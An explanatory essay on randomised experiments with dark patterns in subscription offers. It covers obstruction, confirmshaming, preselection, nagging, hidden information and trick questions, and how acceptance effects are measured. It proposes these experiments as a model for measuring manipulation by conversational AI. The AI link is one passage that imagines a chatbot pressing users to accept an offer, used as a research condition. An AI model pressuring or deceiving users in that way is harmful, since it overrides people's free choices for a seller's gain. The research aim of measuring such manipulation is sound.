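# Subscription Experiments on Dark Patterns as a Model for Measuring Manipulation by Conversational AI

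## What the subscription experiments measure

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers, confuses or pressures people into a choice that serves the seller and that they might not otherwise make. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010 for tricks that lead people to buy or sign up for things they did not mean to. Firms presumably knew a good deal about how well such tricks worked from their own sales tests, which they kept private. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) presented what they call the first public evidence, from an experiment that randomly varied how hard it was to decline a paid identity-theft protection plan. Other groups have since run similar experiments. These experiments are a possible model for measuring manipulation by conversational AI.

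"Subscription experiments" is a loose name for this work. *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (Zac, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offered people an investment product with a minimum stake of £10, which is a purchase rather than a subscription. The University of Chicago's *Designed to Deceive* put more than 1,500 people through a Netflix-like sign-up process for a simulated streaming service, but the researchers counted permissions to collect data, and payment played no part in the result. In the two studies that did put a price on the offer, participants were led to believe that they would pay, but the products were fictitious and no one lost money.

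### One offer, two screens

In an invented example, a monthly service costs £8. The plain screen has a short text describing the service and its price, with two buttons of equal size below it, "Accept" and "Decline". The altered screen keeps the text, the price and the "Accept" button but replaces "Decline" with a button labelled "Other options". Anyone who wants to refuse must press it and look for the refusal on a further screen. The offer is the same, but refusing takes longer, and a person in a hurry may not realise that it is possible.

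Suppose 10 percent of people accept on the plain screen and 20 percent on the altered one. If the seller had used the plain screen in March and the altered one in April, the season, an advertising campaign or a different mix of visitors might explain the gap. Random assignment removes these explanations. When chance decides who sees which screen, groups of reasonable size have roughly the same mix of incomes and of eager and wary people. The screen is then the only systematic difference between the groups, so researchers can attribute any gap too large to be luck to the screen.

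Researchers can also check whether random assignment produced similar groups. Zac and colleagues recruited 2,500 volunteers in the United Kingdom and ended with 2,252 complete records. They compared the groups with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. Most personal characteristics matched across the groups, but income did not. Zac and colleagues reply that income had little to do with how well the dark patterns worked. That is only a partial answer, because income could still distort the comparison if richer people accept an investment offer more readily on every screen, including the plain one. Still, testing many characteristics is likely to turn up an occasional mismatch by chance, and this one does little to weaken the study.

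People who leave after random assignment pose a harder problem. Someone who closes the window in irritation instead of clicking through another refusal screen has in effect refused. If the researchers discard her record as incomplete, the acceptance rate in her group rises even though no more people accepted.

The plain screen, or *neutral control*, makes the same offer with equally easy ways to accept and decline. It shows how many people want the thing anyway, and that number can be large. In a preliminary field experiment, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that randomly varied the cookie-consent requests they met on the web. Without dark patterns, people still accepted all cookies more than half the time. Someone who saw only a manipulative banner's high acceptance rate would have attributed to the banner much consent that people give freely.

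The control conditions differ in details that affect how neutral they are, so a baseline from one study cannot be used for another. In the control condition of Zac and colleagues, the button that led to payment was green and the "Reject" button was red, colours that already hint at which one to choose. Luguri and Strahilevitz told all participants, including the control group, that they were already enrolled, so their baseline is the share of people who stay in a plan that is easy to leave.

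### Four tactics

In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) searched about 11,000 shopping websites and found 1,818 instances of dark patterns, of 15 types, on about 11 percent of the sites. They call this a lower bound because their software read only text and covered only a sample of product pages. Four tactics matter most for what follows.

*Confirmshaming* means wording the refusal so that the person who refuses looks careless or foolish. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a button that reads "No thanks, I prefer to stay uninformed". The paper's test for the tactic requires a clear pair of choices, legible guilt-inducing wording on the refusal, and neutral or positive wording on the acceptance. Researchers link confirmshaming to the *framing effect*, the tendency to decide differently when the same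 information is presented differently. Shame also contributes, since refusing means endorsing an unflattering description of oneself.

*Obstruction* means making refusal or cancellation take more steps, time or effort than acceptance. The "Other options" button is a mild case. *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026) describes a stronger one, the many-step process for cancelling Amazon Prime, which the US Federal Trade Commission challenged legally. A service that is easy to enter and hard to refuse or leave is usually called a *roach motel*. Zac and colleagues attribute its effect to impatience, inertia and *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people give the present so much extra weight that a minute of tedious clicking now outweighs months of fees later. Small obstacles can be enough. Among the cookie-consent designs that Farronato and colleagues varied, putting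 the options behind one additional click was the most effective, while purely visual changes had less effect.

With *preselection*, the seller's preferred option is the default and takes effect unless the person changes it. *Staying at the Roach Motel* (2023), a comparison of real subscription and cancellation processes in several countries, reports that a British test customer who had begun to cancel saw a screen showing her current plan beside a yearly one, with the yearly one already selected. Preselection relies on the *default effect*, the tendency to stay with whatever option one starts with, which Mathur and colleagues attribute to inertia.

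*Nagging* is repeating a request after the person has declined it, as when a pop-up for a free trial comes back on every page after a click on "Not now". It wears down patience, and *Dark Patterns in Online Shopping* (2021) notes that such interruptions can irritate people so much that they buy just to get past them. Unlike the other tactics, nagging has no fixed look. *SusBench* (2025), which tests how well AI programs that operate websites cope with dark patterns, leaves it out because it has no definable structure on the screen. Nagging needs no buttons, and a single screenshot cannot show it because it depends on what happens after a refusal.

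These links between tactics and biases are interpretations, because an acceptance count shows that a design worked but not why. Someone who accepts to avoid four more screens may be showing hyperbolic discounting, but she may also have sensibly judged that cancelling next week would be easier, or thought that refusing was impossible.

### Why a higher acceptance rate is not enough

A third screen in the invented offer could keep the plain "Decline" button but explain much better what the service covers and when a customer would need it. If 20 percent accepted here too, the result would be the same as for the screen with "Other options", yet few people would say that the seller had manipulated anyone by explaining the product well. Mathur and colleagues make the same point with real cases. They say that showing several photographs of a product or allowing returns helps persuade customers but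 is not a dark pattern, because it does not subvert the decision.

Zac and colleagues separate dark patterns from benign nudges by two criteria, the purpose of the design and its main beneficiary. The criteria are sensible but difficult to apply from outside. Purposes are seldom on record, and the seller gains from the clear explanation as much as from the missing "Decline" button. Mathur and colleagues offer something easier to inspect, a list of properties that a design may have:

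- it places unequal burdens on the choices;
- it conceals its own influence;
- it creates false beliefs;
- it hides or delays information;
- it restricts what people can choose.

A reader can establish before any participant clicks that the "Other options" screen has the first property and arguably the fourth, and that the screen with the better explanation has none of them.

The strength of the evidence also depends on what the researchers changed between versions. In one condition of the investment study, the offer differed from the control only in its "Reject" button, which was a pale grey that made it easy to overlook. (This tactic is called *false hierarchy*, making one option look more prominent or more proper than another of equal standing.) The grey button gives people no new information about the product, so a rise in acceptance there is much better evidence of manipulation than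 a rise after a change of wording. This is also the best defence of a proposal by Luguri and Strahilevitz for a numerical threshold, based on randomised comparisons of designs, above which the law would forbid a dark pattern. Such a rule is plausible where the information stays constant and only the burden of refusing varies, but if it covered every change that increases sales, it would forbid good explanations too.

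Researchers therefore look for further signs that the extra acceptances were unwanted. One is that people choose against their own stated preferences, which the European Commission tested in a 2022 experiment with two entertainment packages. Another is that people do not know what they agreed to when asked afterwards. This second sign works for preselection and hidden information, but it will miss confirmshaming and nagging, which people can see. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) accordingly defines dark patterns as designs that work "covertly or overtly", and a test for covert influence alone would miss half the tactics in this section.

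Regret and cancellation come after the decision. Regret is easy to ask about but hard to interpret, since people also regret purchases they made without being manipulated, and some will defend a bad purchase. Cancellation is a more reliable measure because it requires action, but it depends on how easy it is to cancel. A low rate can mean that customers are content or that they are stuck. Both measures need a comparison with the control group, where some people will also change their minds. Zac and colleagues could observe neither because they told participants the truth within moments of the decision.

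### Three ways to state the effect

The acceptance rate is *p₀* in the neutral control and *p₁* in the manipulative condition. Each rate is the number of people who accepted divided by the number randomly assigned to that condition. Researchers compare the two rates in one of three ways, shown here for an invented experiment with acceptance rates of 10 percent in the control and 20 percent in the manipulative condition.

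| Measure | Formula | 10 against 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | *p₁* − *p₀* | 10 points |
| Ratio of rates | *p₁* / *p₀* | 2 |
| Odds ratio | [*p₁* / (1 − *p₁*)] / [*p₀* / (1 − *p₀*)] | 0.25 / 0.111 = 2.25 |

The difference is the easiest measure to convert into a number of people. For every 1,000 who see the altered screen, 100 more accept than would have accepted the plain offer. This is a net figure, so if the pressure also drives away some people who would have accepted the plain offer, it must have led more than 100 others to accept. The difference also shows most directly how much chance might have affected the result. With 500 people in each group, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5.6 to 14.4 percentage points.

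The ratio is more eye-catching, and Luguri and Strahilevitz use it when they report that people who faced mild dark patterns were more than twice as likely to stay enrolled. It can mislead without the baseline, because a rise from 1 to 2 percent is also a doubling but affects only ten more people in a thousand. A high baseline also limits how large the ratio can be. When more than half of people in the control group accept, as with the cookie requests, no design could double the rate.

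The odds ratio compares odds, meaning the number who accept for each one who refuses. It is common because logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces it. At low rates it is close to the ratio of rates, but the two differ more as acceptance becomes more common. If 40 percent of one group and 80 percent of another accept, the ratio of rates is 2 but the odds ratio is 6, so it would be wrong to say the second group was "six times as likely" to accept. If a writer gives both acceptance rates and the step at which the researchers counted them, readers can calculate all three measures.

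### The attraction for research on conversational AI

Persuasion research often relies on self-reports, such as how far people agree with a statement before and after a conversation. Participants may change these answers out of politeness or because they have guessed the purpose of the study. Some work on dark patterns has the same weakness. *Dark patterns in online shopping* (Sin, Harris and colleagues, 2022), for example, measured "purchase impulsivity" in a hypothetical shop. People are less likely to agree to pay just to be polite or helpful, and their decisions are easy to count. A researcher could compare a chatbot that presses users to accept an offer with a neutral control that only describes it, and report the difference in percentage points. But participants have to believe that they will be charged. Zac and colleagues note that participants in the identity-theft experiment hardly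 reacted to the price, and suspect that many of them never thought they would have to pay.

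## Raising the pressure step by step

In Study 1, the earlier of their two experiments, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested how much a seller gains by pressing harder. They randomly assigned American adults to one of three pressure levels: none, mild or aggressive. Comparing one plain screen with one manipulative screen would have shown whether pressure works, but not how much more a seller gains by increasing it. The final sample had 1,963 people, whom the survey firm Dynata recruited to resemble the US adult population. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which left them less room to pick out favorable results afterwards.

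### An enrolment nobody had asked for

Participants believed they were taking part in a survey about privacy. They answered questions about their background and personality, then a long series about what companies may and should do with customers' data. Early in the survey, the researchers also asked for participants' ZIP code, telephone number and how long they had lived at their current address. They asked for these details only so that participants would believe a later claim that the researchers knew where they lived, and they later deleted the answers.

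After about ten minutes, a screen announced that the software was calculating a "privacy propensity score". Every participant then read that they had a heightened concern about privacy and that the researchers had therefore signed them up for a data-protection and credit-monitoring plan. The plan came from a corporate partner, supposedly the largest company of its kind in the country. The first six months would be free, after which the company would bill some participants $2.99 a month and others $8.99. They could cancel at any time. The difference in price had no detectable effect on acceptance.

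The researchers had no card or bank details, and they explained at the end of the survey that the plan and the partner were invented. "Acceptance" in this study means agreeing to keep a plan that the participant may have believed she would later have to pay for.

The control group received the same announcement. Luguri and Strahilevitz call the set-up a "bait and switch", which is also on their own list of dark patterns. They expect that it raised acceptance even without further pressure, because people dislike giving up something they already have and may trust themselves to cancel before the free months run out.

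### From one screen to seven

People in the control group saw a single screen with two buttons, "Accept" and "Decline". Either click settled the matter.

In the mild condition, refusing took three screens:

1. The opening screen offered "Accept and continue (recommended)", which was already selected, and "Other options". It combined preselection, false hierarchy and mild obstruction. The word "recommended" also left open who was recommending the plan and why.
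2. Anyone who chose "Other options" had to pick between "I do not want to protect my data or credit history" and a longer, more flattering sentence that accepted the plan. This was confirmshaming.
3. Anyone who still refused had to give a reason. Most of the ready-made reasons sounded foolish. One was that the person's credit rating was already bad, and another was that identity theft had hit 16.7 million Americans in the past year but could not happen to her family. People could also type a reason of their own, or change their minds and sign up.

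The aggressive condition added four screens between the same two opening screens and the same final request for a reason. Three of them explained what identity theft is, what a thief could do with personal data, and how common the crime is. The text was alarming, and a countdown kept people on each screen for at least ten seconds. People could only accept the plan or ask for more information, so nobody could refuse at this stage.

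A *trick question*, worded so that people give an answer they do not intend, followed the third information screen. It warned of the dangers once more and asked, "Are you sure you want to decline this free identity theft protection?" The possible answers were "Yes" and "No, cancel". Someone in a hurry could easily take "No, cancel" to mean cancelling the plan, but clicking it accepted the plan.

Luguri and Strahilevitz describe the cumulative effect of the information screens as nagging. This fits because the offer kept coming back after people had tried to refuse it. But the same screens also made people wait and showed them text meant to frighten them, so Study 1 cannot show the effect of repetition alone. In *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues (2025) claim to provide the first published evidence that nagging works independently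 of other tactics.

### Acceptance at the three levels

Acceptance rose from 11.3 percent in the control group to 25.8 percent under mild pressure and 41.9 percent under aggressive pressure. These rates leave out everyone who quit during the offer. If quitting counts as refusing, the rates are 11.3, 25.4 and 37.2 percent.

| | Control | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who accepted | 73 | 155 | 217 |
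| People who accepted or refused | 644 | 600 | 518 |
| Acceptance rate without dropouts | 11.3% | 25.8% | 41.9% |
| Difference from control | – | 14.5 points | 30.6 points |
| Ratio to control | – | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Dropouts during the offer | not reported | 9 | 65 |
| Acceptance rate with dropouts as refusals | 11.3% | 25.4% | 37.2% |
| Difference from control | – | 14.1 points | 25.9 points |
| Ratio to control | – | 2.2 | 3.3 |

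The groups total 1,836 people, including dropouts, not 1,963. Most of the other 127 presumably quit the survey before they reached the offer.

Under mild pressure, the acceptance rate was 2.28 times the control rate. This is an increase of 128 percent, not the "228% increase" that Luguri and Strahilevitz report. Likewise, their "371% increase" under aggressive pressure is an increase of about 271 percent.

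Including dropouts hardly changes the rate in the mild condition, but it lowers the rate in the aggressive condition by almost five percentage points. The rates that include dropouts measure the effect better, since most people who quit had in effect refused. Luguri and Strahilevitz summarise the aggressive result as "almost four times" the control rate, but this is true only when dropouts are excluded, and the figure is a little over three times when they are included.

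Dropouts can also be counted as enrolled. Under the cover story, participants were already enrolled and would owe money unless they opted out, so anyone who closed the window would still have been a customer. Counted this way, the rates are 26.9 percent under mild pressure and 48.4 percent under aggressive pressure. They are a fair estimate of how many people the seller could have billed, though a poor measure of how many the screens persuaded.

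The main result is too large to be explained by chance. When dropouts are counted as refusals, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 10 to 18 percentage points for the mild effect and about 21 to 31 for the aggressive effect. The aggressive effect was 11.8 points larger than the mild one, with an interval of about 6.5 to 17.

Luguri and Strahilevitz call these effects enormous by the standards of social science. They compare the effects with those of shop designs that encourage impulse buying, which have raised sales by at least 10 percent, and of moving toothbrushes to eye level, which raised their sales by 8 percent. This comparison makes the dark patterns look too strong, because toothbrush shoppers pay at once, whereas these participants faced no bill for six months and never entered a card number. The low baseline also inflates the relative increase. In absolute terms, mild pressure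 produced about 140 additional acceptances per 1,000 people.

### Where people gave in

The researchers recorded every click, so they could see on which screen each person accepted. In the mild group, 117 people accepted on the first screen, 35 on the second and 3 on the last. In the aggressive group, 141 accepted on the first screen, 22 on the second and 54 across the remaining five.

Up to this point the two groups had seen the same thing. By the end of the second screen, about 25 percent of the mild group and 28 percent of the aggressive group had accepted, with dropouts included in the totals. The remaining screens added 0.5 percentage points in the mild group and 9.3 in the aggressive group, so most of the overall effect came from two screens that would look normal on an ordinary website.

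The identical screens also serve as a check on the experiment. Any gap between the groups on these screens cannot come from the additional pressure, because nobody had faced it yet. On the opening screen alone, the groups differed by five points, with 19.2 percent in the mild group and 24.2 percent in the aggressive one. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 25. After the second screen, the gap had narrowed to three points, which is unremarkable.

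Chance is the most likely explanation, but the exclusions may have contributed. The researchers removed people who said at the end that they had not taken the survey at all seriously, or who finished unusually fast or slowly. Seven irritating screens could affect both how seriously people said they took the survey and how long they spent on it, so these rules may have removed different kinds of people from the two groups. About three of the 11.8 points between mild and aggressive pressure arose before the conditions differed, so the extra screens can account for only about nine.

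It is less clear how those nine points divide among the later screens. Luguri and Strahilevitz attribute 19 percent of all acceptances in the aggressive group to the information screens and 11 percent to the trick question. The opening screen accounts for 65 percent and the second for 10, which brings the total to 105 percent before the last screen, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. Almost nobody in either group accepted on the last screen, according to the paper.

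#### Why the screens cannot be ranked

People who accepted never saw the later screens, so Luguri and Strahilevitz warn against concluding from these counts that the opening screen was the strongest and the request for a reason the weakest.

Suppose that 30 of 100 people give in to almost any pressure and the other 70 never give in. If a seller shows them two equally effective screens in a row, all 30 give in at the first screen and nobody does at the second, because only the other 70 are left. The same happens if the seller swaps the screens, so the number of people who give in at each screen depends on the order and doesn't measure how strong the screen is.

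Dividing the acceptances on each screen by the number of people who reached it corrects for the shrinking number of people but not for their growing determination. There may also be a bias in the opposite direction. People had sat through at least 30 seconds of countdowns before they reached the trick question, and some may have misread it because they were tired of reading. Fewer might have fallen for it if it had been shown by itself.

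Luguri and Strahilevitz suspect that many people have met dark patterns before, expect to give in eventually and "surrender early" to save time. If so, some people who accepted on the opening screen were responding to later screens they only imagined, and the wording of the buttons explains fewer of the acceptances. More simply, people may have clicked the preselected answer without reading it, or may not have realised that "Other options" led to a refusal. The counts are consistent with all three explanations. Luguri and Strahilevitz say that testing theirs would require an experiment with the tactics in random order, and in Study 2 they did vary the tactics separately.

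### The cost to the seller

If manipulation annoys customers enough, sellers might have good reason to avoid it even without a law. Study 1 therefore ended by asking participants to rate their mood from 1 ("happy and relaxed") to 7 ("aggravated and annoyed") and their freedom to refuse the plan from 1 ("not at all free") to 7 ("completely free"). They also rated their interest in a follow-up study by the same researchers, a proxy for a customer's willingness to return, and could write comments. Luguri and Strahilevitz report the following results.

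| | Control | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mood (higher is worse) | 2.96 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Share who expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Share who quit during the offer | not reported | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| Average felt freedom to refuse | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

Mild pressure more than doubled acceptance and left mood and anger almost unchanged. A company that judged its design by complaints or satisfaction scores would have noticed nothing wrong. Participants felt slightly less free than the control group, so they did register some of the pressure.

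Under aggressive pressure, however, average mood worsened by about one point, anger doubled, and one person in nine dropped out. The mood scores probably understate the annoyance, because those who dropped out never reached the question. The average rating of how free people felt still stayed above the middle of the scale, which suggests that most thought they could refuse, though perhaps not easily.

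The irritation came entirely from people who declined the plan. Among those who accepted, the pressure level affected neither mood nor interest in a follow-up study. If people who accepted under aggressive pressure were in roughly the same mood as the control group, those who declined must have had an average mood score of about 4.6.

One reason is that people who accepted on the opening screen saw none of the countdowns, while people who declined had to get past all seven screens. The calm of those who accepted does not show that accepting made them content, or that they would have been equally calm if they had resisted. People chose whether to accept, so random assignment no longer guarantees that those who accepted and those who declined were alike. Some of those who accepted may also have been calm only because they had misread the trick question and thought they had refused.

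This pattern is convenient for the seller because the people who are annoyed are not the ones who became customers. Luguri and Strahilevitz conclude that mild dark patterns are more insidious than aggressive ones, because they increase acceptances without a backlash that might restrain the firms using them. The data support this claim about mild pressure, but they do not show that aggressive pressure is bad business. Compared with mild pressure, aggressive pressure produced about 118 more acceptances and about 97 more walkouts per 1,000 people. Whether a firm would gain from this depends on how much it loses in sales and reputation when a non-customer is angry. An experiment with an invented company could not measure that loss, or how customers would feel when the first bill arrived.

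### Education

Luguri and Strahilevitz expected people with less education to be easier to manipulate. Under pressure, less educated people accepted the plan significantly more often than more educated people, but education had no significant relation to acceptance in the control group. The control result counts against the simpler explanation that less educated people were just more interested in the plan.

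After the researchers controlled for income and other characteristics, the relation with education remained significant under mild pressure but not under aggressive pressure. Perhaps seven screens wore down better-educated people too. But this difference in significance does not establish that education mattered more under mild pressure, since the two estimates may be close. The finding is also less secure than the main effect of pressure, because Zac and colleagues found no sign that education changed the effect of dark patterns when people were offered an investment product.

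### Whether this is a dose-response relation

In medicine, a *dose-response relation* describes how a drug's effect changes with the dose. Researchers give groups different amounts of the same drug and compare the results. If the effect grows with the dose, that supports the view that the drug causes it. Plotting the effect against the dose also shows whether doubling the dose is worthwhile. Luguri and Strahilevitz borrow this language when they describe different "dosages" of dark patterns.

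Part of the analogy holds. The experiment randomly assigned people to levels of pressure, and acceptance rose at both steps. Some people who had resisted the first two screens accepted after seeing more, so a little pressure is not enough to win over everyone who can be won over.

Going from one screen to three raised acceptance by 14.1 points, or about seven points per screen. Going from three to seven raised it by another 11.8 points, or about three per screen. The smaller gain per screen doesn't establish diminishing returns, because the screens were not equal doses of one thing. The aggressive condition added forced waiting, frightening text and a trick question, none of which were in the mild condition. This is like a trial that compares a placebo, one drug, and that drug combined with three others. Such a trial could show that the combination works better than the one drug, but not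 what a higher dose of that drug would do.

The same applies to the backlash. Mood barely changed between no pressure and mild pressure, then worsened sharply under aggressive pressure, which suggests a threshold beyond which people lose patience. But the countdown timers might irritate people however few screens there are, in which case the choice of tactic would explain the worse mood better than the amount of pressure.

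Another difference from a drug trial is that participants partly determined their own dose. The aggressive condition had a maximum of seven screens, but each person saw only as many as it took to accept, refuse or leave. Those who saw all seven were the most determined to refuse. If researchers compared people within the aggressive condition by the number of screens they saw, more pressure would appear to *reduce* acceptance. The same would happen in a conversation, where the person who refuses longest hears the most requests. Only comparing the whole randomly assigned groups avoids this error.

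A proper dose series would vary one element at a time. For example, researchers could show different groups zero, one, two or three of the information screens, each with the same countdown and equally alarming text, and keep everything else the same. Comparing the groups would then show how much each additional screen adds to acceptance and at what point people start to quit.

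## Separating one tactic from another

Luguri and Strahilevitz ran Study 2 to separate the kinds of tactics that Study 1 had combined. They recruited 3,777 American adults, again chosen to resemble the population, and offered them a similar data-protection plan with one free month instead of six. They randomly assigned each participant to see between zero and three dark patterns. As in Study 1, participants had reason to expect a bill later, but the researchers never charged them.

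### Five texts and four sets of buttons

The experiment varied the text that presented the offer, which Luguri and Strahilevitz call its content, separately from the buttons for answering it, which they call its form. Five texts and four sets of buttons made 20 combinations. An invented grid with two of each shows how such a design separates the tactics:

| Acceptance rate | "Accept" / "Decline" | "Accept" / "Other options" | Average |
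|---|---|---|---|
| Price in normal type | 10% | 16% | 13% |
| Price in small grey type | 20% | 26% | 23% |
| Average | 15% | 21% | |

Both rows contain the same mix of buttons and differ only in how the screen shows the price, so the 10-point gap between the row averages is the effect of hiding the price. Likewise, the 6-point gap between the column averages is the effect of obstruction. Researchers call this a *factorial design*. Every participant counts in both comparisons, so two separate experiments would need twice as many people to measure both effects as precisely.

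An average can also be misleading when the effect of one tactic depends on another, which statisticians call an *interaction*. If the bottom right cell were 40 percent instead of 26, obstruction would add 6 points when the price is clear and 20 when it is hidden, and the average of 13 would describe neither case. Study 2 was large enough to detect only large interactions, because its 3,777 participants were spread over 20 cells, with about 189 in each. The margin of error is about 8 points in either direction for a comparison of two cells, and about 11 for an estimate of an interaction between two tactics.

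Confirmshaming and obstruction are also hard to combine, because confirmshaming rewords the button for refusing, while obstruction removes that button from the first screen. People assigned both cannot have seen both tactics in their usual form.

### What each tactic added

For the five texts, Luguri and Strahilevitz report these acceptance rates:

| Text | What was different | Acceptance rate | Difference from control text |
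|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Plain offer | 14.8% | – |
| Scarcity | Three trial memberships left, 60 seconds to decide | 14.3% | −0.5 points |
| Confirmshaming | Refusal worded "I don't care about protecting my data or credit history" | 19.6% | 4.8 points |
| Social proof | 1,657 other participants had accepted in three weeks | 22.1% | 7.3 points |
| Hidden information | Price only in small grey type at the bottom of the page | 30.1% | 15.3 points |

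The rates for the four sets of buttons lie closer together:

| Buttons | What was different | Acceptance rate | Difference from control buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | "Accept" and "Decline" | 16.7% | – |
| Recommended | "Accept (recommended)" and "Decline" | 18.1% | 1.4 points |
| Preselection | "Accept" already selected | 20.1% | 3.4 points |
| Obstruction | "Accept and continue" and "Other options" | 23.6% | 6.9 points |

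Both "control" rows include people who were shown one of the tactics. The 14.8 percent for the control text is an average over all four sets of buttons, including the obstructive one, and the 16.7 percent for the control buttons is an average over all five texts. Only one of the 20 conditions, the control text with the control buttons, used none of these tactics.

If the groups were about equal in size, hidden information added between 11 and 19 points, with 95 percent confidence, clearly more than the other texts. Confirmshaming and social proof both did better than the control text, but the 2.5-point gap between them could easily be due to chance.

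The evidence for preselection is weak. Its p-value is 0.045, which means that if preselection had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 45 times in 1,000. The confidence interval runs from barely above zero to nearly 7 points. Study 2 also included seven comparisons with a control, four for the texts and three for the buttons. If none of the tactics worked and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 30 percent chance of at least one p-value below the usual limit of 0.05. Preselection may well matter, since much other evidence supports the default effect, but Study 2 alone is not enough to show that it does.

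People in the obstruction condition who clicked "Other options" randomly saw either a simple yes-or-no question or two screens about identity theft, each with a 15-second countdown. The condition therefore covers both a brief extra step and a wait of at least 30 seconds.

The scarcity result is surprising, because countdowns and "only three left" notices are common in online shops. But Study 2 tested only one scarcity message, which also congratulated people on having been selected. Its claim that a digital service had only three memberships left was not very believable, whereas a hotel could plausibly have only three rooms left. The same caution applies to every row, because each shows the result for only one wording of a tactic.

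Hidden information had the largest effect, doubling acceptance. People who overlooked the grey type probably thought they were accepting a free month and did not realise that they would be billed at all. Hiding the exact amount is unlikely to explain the effect, because participants hardly reacted to whether the plan cost $8.99 or $38.99 a month.

Social proof is harder to classify as manipulation, since a true count of previous customers is information that a careful buyer might want. In a 2022 presentation to California's privacy regulator, Strahilevitz proposed a *symmetry principle*. A seller who states how many people accepted would have to state just as prominently how many declined, and a seller who asks "Are you sure?" after a refusal would also have to ask it after an acceptance. He meant this as a rule for regulators, but it would also give researchers a better control condition.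 An experiment could compare the one-sided count with the two-sided one, and any difference in acceptance rates would come from omitting the refusals rather than from mentioning other customers.

### Why the bundles were stronger

Most single tactics changed acceptance far less than the bundles in Study 1, where the mild bundle added 14.1 points and the aggressive bundle added 25.9. Hidden information was an exception, since it alone raised acceptance about as much as the mild bundle.

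The results of the two studies are fairly consistent. The mild condition in Study 1 consisted mainly of a preselected answer, the word "recommended", an "Other options" button and a shaming refusal. In Study 2 these four tactics added 3.4, 1.4, 6.9 and 4.8 points. Their sum, 16.5 points, is close to the 14.1 points that the mild condition produced in Study 1. This suggests that ordinary tactics can add up to a large effect without strengthening one another.

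The agreement may be partly luck. Study 2 had a different free period, and its obstruction was sometimes much harsher than the single detour in the mild condition. The combined margin of error on the four effects is also wide enough that the tactics could have partly cancelled each other out when bundled. A direct test would show all four tactics to one group and each tactic alone to a separate group, with the same offer for everyone.

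### Buyers who did not know that they had bought

After answering the offer, half of the participants saw a further question: "Would you prefer not to decline this free data protection and credit history monitoring?" Because of the double negative, "Yes" accepts the plan and "No" refuses it, but someone in a hurry may well read "Yes" as confirming a refusal.

Acceptance rose from 19.2 to 33.4 percent, but when Luguri and Strahilevitz asked people what they had done, only 16.7 percent said they had accepted. In a group of about 1,890 people, about 630 accepted, and half of those did not know they had.

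Acceptance rose by 14.2 points, and 16.7% of people had accepted without knowing it. Confusion can therefore explain the entire rise, and nothing suggests that the question persuaded anyone to want the plan. This is much stronger evidence of manipulation than a higher acceptance rate alone, because people persuaded by a good explanation would know they had accepted.

A seller who counted sales would see only the 33.4 percent, and even the increase understates the confusion. Some people who wanted the plan presumably clicked "No" and lost it. Suppose that the same share of people misread the question whether or not they wanted the plan, and that 19.2 percent wanted it. If *e* is the share who misread it, the acceptance rate is

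0.192 × (1 − *e*) + 0.808 × *e* = 0.334,

which gives *e* ≈ 0.23. Nearly a quarter of the participants would have given the wrong answer. About 19 percent of the whole group would have bought the plan by mistake and about 4 percent would have refused it by mistake, so the net increase is smaller than the number of errors. The calculation is rough, but its figure for mistaken purchases is near the 16.7 percent that Luguri and Strahilevitz observed.

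Some of the gap may have other causes. People who had clearly refused the first time may have reported that answer because they did not realise that the second question could change that decision, though they would still have become customers without knowingly agreeing. Others may have forgotten what they clicked or answered carelessly, which also happens after a clear question. To measure the wording's effect, researchers should ask everyone what they chose and subtract the error rate among people who saw only plain questions.

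#### Mood and regret

Hidden information, the most effective text, significantly improved participants' mood compared with the control text, perhaps because people who don't know they have bought something have no reason to complain. So did scarcity, perhaps because it congratulated them. Confirmshaming and social proof left mood unchanged, as did every set of buttons. Among people who saw the trick question, those who spent longer on the screen were less interested in taking part in further research. They may have noticed the trick. But the experiment did not assign reading time, and slow readers may also have less patience for surveys in general.

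Regret likewise requires people to know what they chose. In an experiment with cookie-consent dialogs, people who saw a default button accepted cookies for more purposes than the control group and remembered their choice less accurately. When reminded of their choice, they also regretted it more often and found the dialog more deceptive. Without the reminder, people who believe they refused will report no regret.

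Luguri and Strahilevitz also asked respondents whether they planned to cancel, and most in Study 2 thought they probably would. Plans to cancel are a poor measure of regret, though, because a person can gladly accept a free month and intend from the start to leave before the first bill.

### How far the ranking travels

An offer's sponsor can affect how much people trust the offer. In Study 2, some participants read that the sponsor was a university, and others read that it was a company. Acceptance rates differed by sponsor, and they changed again when Luguri and Strahilevitz excluded participants who said they had searched for the company. The ranking of the tactics barely changed in either case.

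The second check is useful because someone who searches for a company and finds no trace of it will doubt that they will be billed. It shares a weakness with the exclusions in Study 1, since a suspicious-looking offer may itself prompt people to search for the company. Even so, the results suggest that a ranking of tactics carries over to a new setting better than the acceptance rates do.

Studies of cookie banners have tested some of the same tactics separately, and they also found that obstruction has more effect than visual changes. In *Dark patterns in consent statements*, Graßl (2019) tested a default, a visual emphasis and obstruction on 228 people. Only obstruction had an effect on consent that was even marginally significant. One reason for the weak results appears in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021). In its first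 experiment, also with 228 people, most participants agreed to every request, which left little room for any tactic to raise consent. In the browser-extension experiment that Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2026) presented at a Federal Trade Commission conference, an extra click also had more effect than changes in appearance. That experiment is more realistic because people saw the banners during their normal browsing. Nobody in these studies was asked to pay, so the results support the ranking of the tactics in Study 2 but not the size of their effects.

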